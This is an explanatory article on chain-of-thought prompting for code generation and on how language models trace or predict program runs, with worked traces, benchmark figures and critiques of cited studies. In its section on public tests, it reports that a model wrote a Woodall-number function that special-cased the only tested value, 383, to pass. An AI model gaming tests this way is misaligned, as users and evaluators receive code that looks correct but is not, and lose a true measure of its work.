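# Chain-of-thought prompting for writing programs, and whether a model's simulated run can replace a real one

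## What is chain-of-thought prompting for code, and what is a simulated run?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. When the answer is a computer program, those steps might be a plan, a list of edge cases or a sketch of an algorithm. In a simulated run, the model takes a finished program and predicts in text what it would do on a particular input, without executing it. Programmers normally run a program to find out what it does, but a real run takes time, needs the right software, and can do damage if nobody has vetted the code. Since 2021, researchers have been studying how far these predictions can replace real runs.

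### From a description to a program

Program synthesis, or getting a computer to write programs, is an old ambition of computer science. Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, in *Program Synthesis*, define it as automatically finding a program that satisfies a user's intent, given some specification of that intent. In classical work the specification was a set of logical constraints, or a list of inputs with the outputs the program should give. Language models accept a looser specification of a sentence or two of ordinary language, perhaps with two or three examples, which can leave out requirements. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) assembled 974 short Python exercises called MBPP. One exercise asked for a function to count the most common words in a dictionary. It was clear only from the accompanying tests that the function should return just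 four words, in descending order of frequency.

A language model writes code as it writes prose, one token at a time. Tokens are whole numbers that stand for words and pieces of words; Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which becomes a list of six. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the task and everything written so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, write the probability of a whole program as the product of these steps:

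P(code | task) = P(y₁ | task) × P(y₂ | task, y₁) × P(y₃ | task, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the program. Picking them usually involves some randomness, so the same request can produce a different program each time. Austin and colleagues point out that nobody has to build the grammar of Python into the procedure, because the model learns it from data. No step of the procedure runs the program.

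### What a chain of thought adds

A model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written, and chain-of-thought prompting makes use of this. The name comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). In most of the paper's arithmetic tests, eight worked examples came before each question. Each example had a question, a short passage of reasoning and an answer. One test question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only questions and answers, the model answered 27. When they included reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

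In programming, the reasoning stands between the task and the code. Jin and colleagues split the probability accordingly:

P(code | task) ≈ P(reasoning | task) × P(code | task, reasoning)

The first factor is the chance that the model writes this particular reasoning, and the second is the chance that it then writes this code. The sign is ≈ because the model could have reached the same code through other reasoning. In *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2023) start from the full sum over every possible plan and keep only the term for the most probable one.

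As an invented example, suppose a model finds a sound plan 60% of the time, and writes correct code from 90% of sound plans but only 10% of bad ones. It succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of attempts. If it finds a sound plan only 30% of the time, its success rate drops to 34%. If the same model succeeds 50% of the time when it writes the code directly, planning first raises that rate to 58% in the first case but lowers it to 34% in the second.

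In one example, Jiang and colleagues asked an OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, for a function that finds the n-th number that is both a Fibonacci number and a prime. When the model wrote the code directly, it left out the requirement that the number be prime. When it wrote a four-step plan first, it put the prime check in a separate function and called that function. Other methods set stricter rules for the form of the plan, such as requiring it to be written as sequences, branches and loops.

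A chain of thought that the model writes for itself adds no outside information, so it is not obvious why it helps. Wei and colleagues tested two possible explanations on arithmetic problems. To test whether the gain comes only from the extra computation that extra tokens allow, they had the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, and it scored about the same as with no reasoning at all. To test whether the reasoning only activates relevant knowledge, they placed it after the answer, where it worked less well. Both the content of the steps and their position before the answer seem to matter.

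In Wei and colleagues' experiments, chain-of-thought prompting helped only models of around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning. The researchers inspected 50 correct answers by hand and found that two were right only by chance, because the reasoning was faulty. The experiments covered arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles, but not writing programs.

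### Plans, simulated runs and real runs

Reasoning before the code exists is easy to confuse with a simulated run of code that does exist, because both are text from the same model. An exercise from HumanEval, the set of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released, makes the difference plain. It asks for the sum of the odd numbers that stand in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so a model might begin by writing that it should visit positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and add up whatever is odd. That is a chain of thought about what a program ought to do. The program itself might then be:

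```
1  def odd_sum(numbers):
2      total = 0
3      for i in range(0, len(numbers), 2):
4          if numbers[i] % 2 == 1:
5              total = total + numbers[i]
6      return total
```

Line 3 steps through every second position, and line 4 checks whether the number there leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. For the input [5, 8, 7, 1], the trace, meaning the sequence of lines executed with the values of the variables after each, looks like this:

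| Line | i | total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 (no positions left) | 2 | 12 |
| 6 (returns 12) | 2 | 12 |

A debugging tool can record this table while a computer executes the program. A language model can write an identical table by predicting tokens. The processor gets 12 by adding 5 and 7, while the model writes 12 because it is a probable continuation of the rows above. An error in an early row of the simulated run can make every later row wrong. Researchers often ask only for the final value, whether or not the model writes out the rows first, and this task is called output prediction.

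A model cannot perform a real run by itself because it only emits tokens. Other software has to execute the code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in OpenAI's Codex, the model outputs a request for a command, the surrounding program executes the command, and the command's output goes into the model's next prompt. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides *Coding agent fundamentals*, the returned text is "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s". A model could also produce that line without any command being run, in which case the line would be a prediction.

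### Compiling, running and testing

Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) observe in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* that code has one advantage over prose because a machine can execute it and test whether it is right. Checking code this way involves several operations, each of which catches different mistakes.

Compiling translates a program's text into lower-level instructions. Java programmers do this as a separate step, while Python does it silently whenever someone runs a file (Batchelder, *Is Python interpreted or compiled?*). A compiler rejects text that breaks the language's grammar, such as a line with a missing bracket. Running a program carries out the instructions on an input. A run may finish with a result, stop with an error (for example, if the program tries to read the tenth item of a list of four) or never finish. Testing means running the program on chosen inputs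 and comparing the results with the expected ones. In Python a test can be a single line, `assert odd_sum([5, 8, 7, 1]) == 12`, which raises an error if the two sides differ.

Even with early models, most mistakes showed up only in the program's result. Austin and colleagues found that their smallest models already wrote grammatical Python about 80% of the time. For their largest model, over 63% of the failures were programs that ran and gave a wrong result.

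Researchers also use tests to grade models. An older method compared a program's text with a reference solution, but programs that look quite different can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues therefore counted a program as correct if it passed a set of tests, on average 7.7 for each HumanEval problem. They ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faulty or malicious code away from the rest of the machine.

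The model may receive some of the tests, called public tests, along with the problem. Private tests stay hidden until grading. In the MBPP experiments, the three public tests were also used for grading, and Austin and colleagues found programs that exploited this. One exercise was to check whether a number is a Woodall number (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, and so on). The only Woodall number in the tests was 383, and the model wrote a function that returned true for 383 and false for everything else.

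More often the tests were too weak. In another exercise, the task was to remove the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution the model produced deleted all the occurrences but still passed, because no test string contained the character more than twice. Austin and colleagues then wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model passed the original tests on 33 of these problems and both sets on 29, so about 12% of the apparent successes were false.

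### Counting successes with pass@k

Because a model can write a different program on each attempt, a success rate has to specify the number of attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the grading tests. Drawing k programs and looking gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n for each problem (they used 200), count the c programs that pass, and compute

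pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n, so the fraction is the share of all possible selections that contain nothing but failures.

If 5 of 20 samples are correct, the formula gives 1 − 15/20 = 0.25 for k = 1. For k = 5, there are 15,504 possible selections, and 3,003 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 0.81. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵ gives 0.76. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and too low on average.

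A high pass@k is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the k programs is correct. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the score of an oracle that knows the grading tests and picks the best sample. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, and 77.5% when the oracle could choose among 100. When they instead chose the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, without using the tests, the model solved 44.5%. This last figure is an example of best@k, which counts only the one program that a rule selects from k. A better rule could raise the score from 44.5% to at most 77.5% on these samples, and a simulated run of the tests is one candidate.

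### How the question arose

In 2021, Austin and colleagues tested models of up to 137 billion parameters on MBPP with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The best model generated 80 samples per problem. At least one sample passed the tests for 59.6% of the problems, but only about 17% of the individual samples were correct.

They then gave the same model the exercises' reference programs and asked what each would return on a given input. From the code alone, it was right 16.4% of the time. Adding two examples of other inputs with their outputs raised this to 28.8%, its best score. But the two examples without the code already gave 27.2%, so including the code, which fully determines the answer, added only 1.6 points. Further training on the task raised the score from code alone to 20.8%. A model could therefore write working programs and still be generally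 unable to predict what a program would do.

Those figures are now out of date. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate computations on "scratchpads", with a particular focus on programs, before Wei and colleagues named chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. Today's leading coding models are reasoning models, which developers train, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write a long chain of thought without being asked. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison described an early one, from September 2024, as an extension of the "think step by step" prompt. Reasoning models commonly work as coding agents, over many steps and with tools such as a file reader and a command line, so they can run their code and read the output before deciding what to do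 next.

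## How is step-by-step prompting used to write code, and how much does it help?

One HumanEval exercise is to write a function that returns the second-smallest number in a list, or `None` if there isn't one. A model that goes straight to the code might write this:

```
def second_smallest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[1]
```

The function gives the right answer for [5, 1, 4]. For [1, 1] it returns 1, although that list has no second-smallest number, and for a list with only one number it stops with an error. Researchers have devised many prompts that get a model to work through a task in writing before it writes the code. They differ mainly in what the model has to write first.

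### Thinking aloud and planning

The simplest method adds the words "Let's think step by step" to the task. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, put this phrase in a comment just before the code. The prompt contains no examples and sets no format. For the task of finding the second-smallest number, a model might write that it should sort the list, that the smallest number will then come first, and that the answer must be in second place. Each step sounds right, but together they lead to the same faulty function, because nothing in the prompt directs the model to handle duplicates.

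Early results with this kind of free reasoning were poor. *CodeCoT* (2023) reported that plain chain of thought could score below direct generation on HumanEval because the programs followed sensible logic but contained syntax errors. Its remedy was to have the model write test cases as well, and to run the code on them to expose the errors. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, code-davinci-002 scored 18.0% on HumanEval with the step-by-step prompt, against 48.1% with direct generation. The score was 50.6% when the model wrote its reasoning first and received it back in a separate prompt that asked only for code. Much of the drop seems to have come from mixing prose and code in one output.

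Jiang and colleagues' own method, self-planning, always keeps the two apart. The first prompt shows the model eight tasks, each with a handwritten plan, and then the new task. A plan is a numbered list of short commands, and each command covers one subtask without going into detail. "Check if a number is prime" is a good step, and a description of how to test every possible divisor is not. For the second-smallest number, the model might write:

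1. Remove duplicates from the list.
2. If fewer than two numbers remain, return None.
3. Sort the remaining numbers.
4. Return the second one.

The second prompt contains the task and this plan, and the model turns them into code.

On the 156 HumanEval problems that had not served as examples, self-planning raised code-davinci-002's score from 48.1% (75 problems solved) to 60.3% (94 solved). Some of that gain came from the examples alone, since a prompt with eight solved tasks and no plans gave 52.6%. Examples with detailed line-by-line reasoning gave 53.9%. Planning helped more on harder problems, adding 6 points on those rated easiest and 19 on those rated hardest.

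The benefit depended heavily on where the plan came from. When Jiang and colleagues derived the plans from the reference solutions, the same model reached 74.4%. A smaller model with 13 billion parameters could use good plans but couldn't write them. Its score fell from 34.0% to 30.1% when it followed its own plans, but rose to 44.9% with plans from code-davinci-002.

Detailed reasoning also made a model's programs too similar to one another, which hurt results when the model got several attempts at a problem. With ten tries, direct generation solved 75.0% of the problems at least once, while line-by-line reasoning solved only 68.6%. Self-planning, which uses looser steps, kept the programs varied and solved 76.3%.

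### Structure, modules and goals

A numbered list can leave it unclear which steps belong inside a loop. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation*, give the example of a plan with two separate "iterate" steps, where a reader can't tell how much of what follows each one covers. Their structured chain of thought starts with the inputs and outputs and their types. The model then lays out the solution with the three structures from which any program can be built: sequence (one step after another), branch (if this, do that) and loop (repeat). For the second-smallest number, it might write:

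```
Input: numbers: list of int
Output: second: int or None
1: Set smallest and second to None
2: for each number in numbers:
3:     if smallest is None or the number is below smallest:
4:         copy smallest into second, then store the number in smallest
5:     else if the number is above smallest,
          and second is None or the number is below second:
6:         store the number in second
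7: return second
```

The "int or None" on the outline's second line already raises the case that the one-line function missed. The outline then goes back to the model in another prompt, with a warning that it may contain errors and an instruction to check it and write the code.

With gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, the structured method raised HumanEval pass@1 from 53.29% for ordinary chain of thought to 60.64%, a gain of about 7 percentage points, or 13.79% in relative terms. Ordinary chain of thought had itself added only 0.82 points to few-shot prompting. But the comparison is flawed because Li and colleagues sampled the two methods differently. For ordinary chain of thought, they sampled both reasoning and code at a temperature of 0.8 (temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). For the structured method, they sampled only the outlines that way and had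 the model write the code with no randomness, which by itself may raise pass@1. A fairer test of the structures removed the sequences, branches and loops but kept the statement of inputs and outputs. The score fell to 55.67%, so the structures added about 5 points. With five attempts per problem, the structured method's total advantage over ordinary chain of thought shrank to less than 2 points.

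*CodeChain* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to larger programs, which experienced programmers divide into separate functions. The model outlines the functions it will need, with a header and a short description for each, before writing the code for them. To find the second-smallest number, it might outline `distinct_sorted(numbers)` and `item_or_none(numbers, position)`.

The model then writes and revises programs in a loop. It writes 20 programs, and the software runs them on the public tests and discards those that fail. The software collects the functions from the remaining programs, groups similar ones and picks the most typical function of each group. It puts these in a new prompt, with an instruction to reuse or adapt them, and the model writes 20 more programs. The loop runs for up to five rounds.

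Le and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on validation problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises that runs up to competition level. GPT-3.5 solved 26.00% of the problems when prompted directly. The modular prompt alone lowered this to 22.43%, perhaps because models had seen too little neatly divided code in training. Adding a round of revision based on typical whole programs, without the filter, gave 21.71%. The modular approach beat direct prompting only with the filter, which ran the programs and discarded those that failed. The score was then 30.16% when the revision reused whole programs and 35.11% when it reused single functions.

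All of these methods describe how to solve a task. Yeo, Hwang and Ma, in *Chain of Grounded Objectives*, have the model state only what the program must achieve. Their instruction is "Write objectives for the problem", and a model might respond with two lines:

- Return the second-smallest distinct number.
- Return None if there are fewer than two distinct numbers.

The model chooses the algorithm later, when it writes the code. On HumanEval, this method raised the score of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, from 54.4% to 62.4%, compared with 60.1% for self-planning. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained less, rising from 71.6% to 74.6%, and reached 75.4% with a longer method in which the model writes requirements and then pseudocode. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the objectives took about 115 tokens per HumanEval problem, compared with 362 for the pseudocode method.

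On LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems, the results depended on difficulty. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 20.0% of the hard problems directly, 16.7% with self-planning and 24.4% with objectives. With Llama 3.1 70B, self-planning lowered the score on hard problems by about a point, while objectives raised it by about a point. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, plans helped most on the hardest tasks. But HumanEval's hardest tasks are much easier than LiveCodeBench's, and a plan may only help if the model can find a correct one.

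These scores cannot be compared across studies. GPT-3.5-Turbo, writing code directly, solved 49.73% of HumanEval in Li and colleagues' experiments and 71.6% in Yeo and colleagues'. That 22-point gap is larger than any gain either team attributes to a prompt. One team sampled at random from a March 2023 version of the model, and the other took the most probable token at every step.

### Reasoning only when the task calls for it

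Reasoning first can also lead a model to a wrong answer when it would have been right without it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the task was to find the smallest number of products that cost exactly n dollars in total. When the model wrote the code directly, it used dynamic programming, which builds up the best answer for each amount from the best answers for smaller amounts. When the same model reasoned first, its reasoning included a step that kept subtracting product prices from the total, and the code followed that greedy method. If the products cost 1, 3 and 4 dollars and the total is 6, always taking the most expensive product that fits gives three products (4 + 1 + 1), but two are enough (3 + 3).

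Zhu and colleagues therefore let the model reason only where it seems unsure. Their software checks at the start of each new line of code, where the model commits itself to what comes next. One of their two measures of uncertainty is

U = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two likeliest next tokens. If, after the header of the second-smallest function, the model gives 50% to `return` and 40% to the name of a new variable, then U = 0.9. If it gives them 97% and 2%, then U = 0.05. The other measure is the entropy of all the possible next tokens, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, divided by its maximum so that it also runs from 0 to 1. Above a chosen threshold, the model writes several short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a version of the next line. The software keeps the version in which the model's first choice of token led its second by the widest average margin.

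The selective method raised the HumanEval score of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, a small open coding model, from 48.1% to 56.1%, compared with 54.2% for self-planning and 40.8% for "Let's think step by step". On MHPP, a set of 210 harder Python problems, the selective method scored 26.2%, while the other two scored below direct generation. The size of the gain over direct generation is uncertain because the paper lists the direct score as 23.3% in one place and 24.7% in another, a difference of three to six problems from the selective method's score. The effect of the threshold is more convincing. When the researchers set it so low that the model reasoned at nearly every line, the model did worse than with no reasoning.

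A cruder approach decides once for each task whether the model should reason before coding. *Intention Chain-of-Thought Prompting with Dynamic Routing for Code Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RoutingGen, a system in which a small model labels each task simple or complex. Simple tasks get a few-shot prompt. For complex ones, the model first writes a specification of inputs and outputs, then an idea that names the algorithm and estimates how its running time grows with the input. The second-smallest exercise would probably count as simple, so the model would write the code at once. RoutingGen cut token use by 46% on average.

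Its results with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, show that reasoning about every task can lower scores. On the easy MBPP exercises, direct generation scored 88.99%, reasoning about every task scored 80.70%, and routing scored 90.21%. On HumanEval, reasoning about every task helped, and routing kept nearly all of the benefit. The same experiments also give reason to doubt older methods, since self-planning scored 80.37% on HumanEval with this model, about 5 points below direct generation. However, researchers may run a rival's method less carefully than its inventors did, so a comparison by people who aren't testing a method of their own would be stronger evidence.

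### Five styles compared

The broadest comparison is by Jin and colleagues, who tested six models, from Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters to GPT-5, on six sets of Python problems and on versions of HumanEval in 12 languages. Each model wrote code by direct generation, with the prompt "Let's think step by step", and with each of three kinds of reasoning supplied to it: a plan in the self-planning style, a structured outline, and a long chain of thought that explored several solutions and corrected itself. Four of the five researchers had earlier developed one of the variants tested, but that variant scored below direct generation on average. The table gives the average pass@1 over all six models.

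| Style | Who wrote the reasoning | Six Python sets (%) | 12 languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | – | 54.10 | 71.26 |
| "Let's think step by step" | the model itself | 52.03 | 72.43 |
| Self-planning | GPT-5-Mini | 57.60 | 77.24 |
| Structured outline | GPT-5-Mini | 56.65 | 76.47 |
| Long reflective reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | 58.86 | 78.12 |

Jin and colleagues put the average gain from structured methods at 5–12%, and report that these methods reached 85–95% of the accuracy of long reasoning with about a tenth of its tokens. The token figure is sound, since structured methods used 200–700 tokens per problem and long reasoning used 2,000–7,000. The other two figures are hard to reconcile with the averages. On the Python sets, self-planning added 3.5 points (roughly 6% in relative terms) and structured outlines added about 2.5 (roughly 5%). Both methods reached more than 95% of long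 reasoning's score, but direct generation also reaches most of that score, so it is better to compare the gains. Self-planning's gain was about three quarters of long reasoning's, and the gain from structured outlines was a little over half.

The effects behind these averages vary widely by task. On MHPP, plans raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 23.81% to 52.38%, and even GPT-5's rose from 57.14% to 68.10%. On MBPP, plans lowered the scores of four of the six models. "Let's think step by step" lowered scores most on BigCodeBench, whose problems involve many calls to existing software libraries. Two of the Qwen models fell from 31.76% to 14.19% there.

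Self-planning also helped more in statically typed languages such as Java and Go, where a compiler checks before the program runs that each value has the right type, such as a number or a piece of text. It added 7.0 points in these languages and 4.5 in dynamically typed ones such as Python and JavaScript, where type errors appear only during the run. With long reasoning, the gap between the two groups was only about a point.

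To see why the same outline helped some models more than others, the researchers examined 174 cases in which a larger and a smaller model of one family received identical reasoning and only one succeeded. The larger model succeeded in about two thirds of them. Most of the failures were mistakes about types or limits, such as reading past the end of a list. In the second-smallest exercise, the outline included a check for lists of identical numbers, but Qwen2.5-Coder-7B left it out of its code, while the 32-billion-parameter version included it. A correct plan doesn't guarantee code that follows it. Larger models made a different kind of mistake. In one case, the 32-billion-parameter model used a cleverer way to simplify fractions but didn't import the mathematics library that its code needed.

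The study provides limited evidence about prompting because a model reasoned for itself only in the "think step by step" condition, as the table's second column shows. In the three conditions that did better, it received reasoning from GPT-5-Mini or DeepSeek-R1. When GPT-3.5-Turbo improves by 9 points with a plan from GPT-5-Mini, a much newer model has done part of the work. The study gives no score for GPT-5-Mini or DeepSeek-R1 writing the programs alone, so it can't show whether passing their plans to another model is better than having them write the code too.

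Jin and colleagues also tested the planner's effect directly by keeping the outline's template the same and changing which model filled it in. Across the 12 languages, the models scored 71.94% with no outline, 76.67% with outlines from GPT-5-Mini and 69.17% with outlines from a specially trained model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 lost between 4 and 5 points when it followed the small model's outlines. The small model's outlines were also shorter, averaging 150 tokens against 380, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the reasoning from its amount. Still, weak reasoning did harm even in a neat format, which fits what Jiang and colleagues had seen when a small model followed its own plans.

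### What mutual information explains

To account for these results, Jin and colleagues turn to information theory. Let X be the task, C the reasoning and Y the code. The entropy H(Y | X) measures how uncertain the code remains for someone who knows only the task, and H(Y | X, C) how uncertain it remains for someone who has also read the reasoning. The difference is the conditional mutual information:

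I(Y; C | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, C)

Suppose a model that has read the task is equally likely to write any of four programs. The uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If every plan the model might read narrows the choice to two equally likely programs, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between the plan and the program is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

Reasoning can't remove more uncertainty than a model starts with, so a plan changes little when the model is already nearly certain which program to write. This is consistent with the small gains on easy tasks and for strong models.

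Much of the rest only redescribes the results in terms of information. Jin and colleagues call their analysis conceptual and never estimate how much information a plan carries, using pass@1 and token counts instead. If a higher score is the only evidence that a plan carried more information, then the information can't also explain the higher score. The idea also fits opposite findings equally well. The researchers say plans helped more on hard tasks because uncertainty was greater at the start, but that structured plans helped more in statically typed languages because uncertainty was smaller at the start. The paper also gives an upper limit of L log₂ V bits for reasoning of L tokens from a vocabulary of V. For 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, this is about 3,300 bits. The limit rules out very little, since 200 tokens are enough to write a short program.

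The formula also ignores whether the code is right, which is a deeper problem. In the example with four programs, the plan is worth 1 bit even if both of the remaining programs are wrong. Letting Y stand for the correct reference solution instead of the model's code doesn't fix this, because a planner that sees only the task has no access to that solution. Once the task is fixed, the plan and the reference solution are statistically independent, so their mutual information is exactly zero, however good the plan is. A good plan provides the result of computation that the coding model might not have managed alone, and entropy doesn't measure computation.

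The formula also doesn't explain the harm from weak outlines. Jin and colleagues suggest that poor reasoning can raise uncertainty about the code. A single misleading plan can do that, but across all the plans a model might receive, plans cannot raise uncertainty on average, because conditional mutual information is never negative. A simpler explanation is that the models wrote bad code because they followed bad outlines.

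### What prompting adds to reasoning models

Most of the models in these studies wrote out their reasoning only when prompted. Reasoning models do this anyway, so a prompt has less to add. GPT-5 is the clearest case in Jin and colleagues' tests. On the Python sets, plans from another model raised its average of 59.84% by at most 1.5 points, despite the large gain on MHPP. Across the 12 languages, they lowered its score from 85.52% to between 83% and 84%. The plans came from a smaller model of the same generation, so a better planner might have helped more. According to Jin and colleagues, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues on whether models need to learn to reason before coding found that the benefit depends on a model's architecture and size.

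In the newest evidence, *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat the comments a model writes in and above its code as a form of reasoning, since the model reads them as it writes the next lines. They took the opening comments from solutions by three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7, and placed them at the start of four weaker models' answers. When the stronger model's own solution had passed the tests, its comments raised the weaker model's LiveCodeBench score by 17.2 points on average. Comments about a different problem lowered it by 20.8 points.

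The researchers changed one detail of the comments at a time to find out what produced the benefit. In one test, they had a model corrupt a single step or the name of the algorithm while keeping the length and tone the same, and the whole benefit disappeared. For example, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 53.6% to 70.8% with comments from a Gemini model, but was only 48.2% with the corrupted version. When they shuffled the lines of correct comments, about two thirds of the benefit remained. The models seem to have used the lines more as separate hints than as an argument to follow from start to finish. This raises doubts about methods that emphasize the order and layout of a plan, although these comments were much shorter than a typical chain of thought.

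Pan and colleagues then tried to get the same benefit without help from a stronger model. They gave 14 models nine different instructions about comments, such as to explain every design choice or to open with a summary of the strategy. Of the four weaker models, only Qwen3-8B improved by a statistically significant amount, and its gain was about 24% of what it had gained from correct outside comments. Among the other models, the same instruction could help one and harm another. Asking for an opening summary raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by about 6 points but lowered the score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by almost 14. Asking GPT-OSS-120B to explain its choices raised its score by 6. None of the nine instructions helped Grok-4.1-Fast, which had the highest starting score.

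They also tested planning in its classic form on two models they expected to respond well, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. One version had the model write a plan and then the code in a single answer, and the other split this into two prompts, much as self-planning did in 2023. The four scores changed by −0.6 to +1.9 points, and no change was statistically significant.

A model's own comments can still help it. When Pan and colleagues forbade comments, Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google that normally writes many of them, lost 14.5 points. The model was already getting the full benefit of its own comments, and asking for more added nothing. Correct ideas from a stronger model still helped a great deal, and a programmer who knows the right algorithm, or a requirement that the task leaves out, could presumably supply them too. How much that would help the strongest models is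 less clear, because in this study Claude Opus 4.7 only gave comments and never received any.

### Every gain was measured by real runs

The scores above all count programs that passed tests when run on a computer. No study scored a prompt by how convincing its reasoning looked, and the greedy solution to the shopping problem shows the risk of doing so. CodeCoT and CodeChain also need real runs to produce their programs.

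The measured gains are therefore only as reliable as the tests. Jiang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of HumanEval with over 100 additional tests per problem. Self-planning's lead over line-by-line reasoning fell from 6.4 points to 0.7, but self-planning was still 9 points ahead of direct generation. In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, objectives gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 3-point lead on the original tests but a lead of less than 1 point on a stricter set, while the gain for the small Llama model remained.

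## How does a model simulate a program step by step?

A computer running a program takes as many steps as the program requires, but a language model can't do that when choosing its next token. Almost all of today's language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Meta's Code World Model, for example, uses the same 64 layers whether it is asked for 2 + 2 or for the result of a loop that runs 5,000 times.

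Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, suggested that this fixed depth is one reason a model could write a program and still fail to predict what it would return. Without changing the network, they had the model write its intermediate results on a scratchpad before answering. Every new token takes another pass through the layers, so a longer scratchpad means more computation. The scratchpad also stores the program's variables, which the model can read back later. Writing a number down keeps it the same from one step to the next, which avoids the small errors that can grow with each operation when a value is held inside the network.

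The model needs the written steps when it answers, and having been trained on them isn't enough. Nye and colleagues showed this by training models to do long addition with written steps, then training them further to give the sum directly. These models did no better than models that had never been trained on the steps.

### A trace worked by hand

One of the test programs in *Show Your Work* doubles a number twice:

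```
1  def f(v0):
2      v0 += 0
3      v4 = 2
4      while v4 > 0:
5          v4 -= 1
6          v0 *= 2
7      return v0
```

Line 2 adds zero, which changes nothing. The variable `v4` counts down the rounds of the loop, and line 6 doubles `v0` in each round. For the call `f(8)`, the trace is:

| Step | Line executed | v0 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2: `v0 += 0` | 8 | – |
| 2 | 3: `v4 = 2` | 8 | 2 |
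| 3 | 4: `while v4 > 0` (true) | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 5: `v4 -= 1` | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 6: `v0 *= 2` | 16 | 1 |
| 6 | 4: `while v4 > 0` (true) | 16 | 1 |
| 7 | 5: `v4 -= 1` | 16 | 0 |
| 8 | 6: `v0 *= 2` | 32 | 0 |
| 9 | 4: `while v4 > 0` (false) | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 7: `return v0` (returns 32) | 32 | 0 |

The model needs only the program and the row above to write each row, and each row takes at most one small calculation. A model that answers directly has to do the work of all ten rows without writing any of them down, or find a shortcut such as 8 × 2 × 2.

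The length of the trace depends on how many steps the program executes, and hardly at all on the length of the code. In this program, a loop of n rounds produces 3n + 4 rows. If line 3 set `v4` to 1,000, the program would be three characters longer and its trace would have 3,004 rows.

### The first results

Nye and colleagues tested a model with 137 billion parameters on 200 synthetic programs like this one. With three worked traces in the prompt, its accuracy was 26.5%, compared with 11% when it gave the output directly. The 26.5% depends on a relaxed scoring rule. The last row of each trace was supposed to store the result under the name `output`, but the model repeatedly named it `v0`, and its score would have been roughly zero under the original rule. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) on 400 such programs, the model no longer needed the relaxed rule and scored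 41.5% with traces and 20% without.

On more realistic programs, tracing at first solved fewer problems than direct prediction. The researchers used the 212 MBPP test problems whose traces fitted into 512 tokens, and counted a problem as solved only if the model predicted the output correctly for all three of its inputs. After training on 374 other problems, the model solved 10.3% by direct prediction and 5.1% by tracing. Tracing was slightly more accurate on individual inputs, at 24.6% against 22.0%.

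More training data reversed the result. The researchers had the model write 80 programs for each training problem, ran them on the problem's inputs and discarded any that crashed. This gave them 17,000 new programs with recorded traces. Many of the programs didn't solve their problem, but this did no harm because the traces still accurately recorded what the programs did. Tracing rose to 17.3%, while direct prediction, trained on the same programs without their traces, fell to 5.1%. Adding 9 million examples of single lines of Python and about 670,000 traces of contest submissions raised tracing to 26.6%.

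The best model predicted 46.0% of the single outputs correctly but only 41.9% of the complete traces, so about one in eleven of its correct outputs came with a mistake somewhere in the trace. The training also made the model worse at writing programs. Nye and colleagues found that, given 80 attempts at each MBPP problem, it wrote a working program for 54% of them, down from 62% before the training.

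### What written steps make possible in theory

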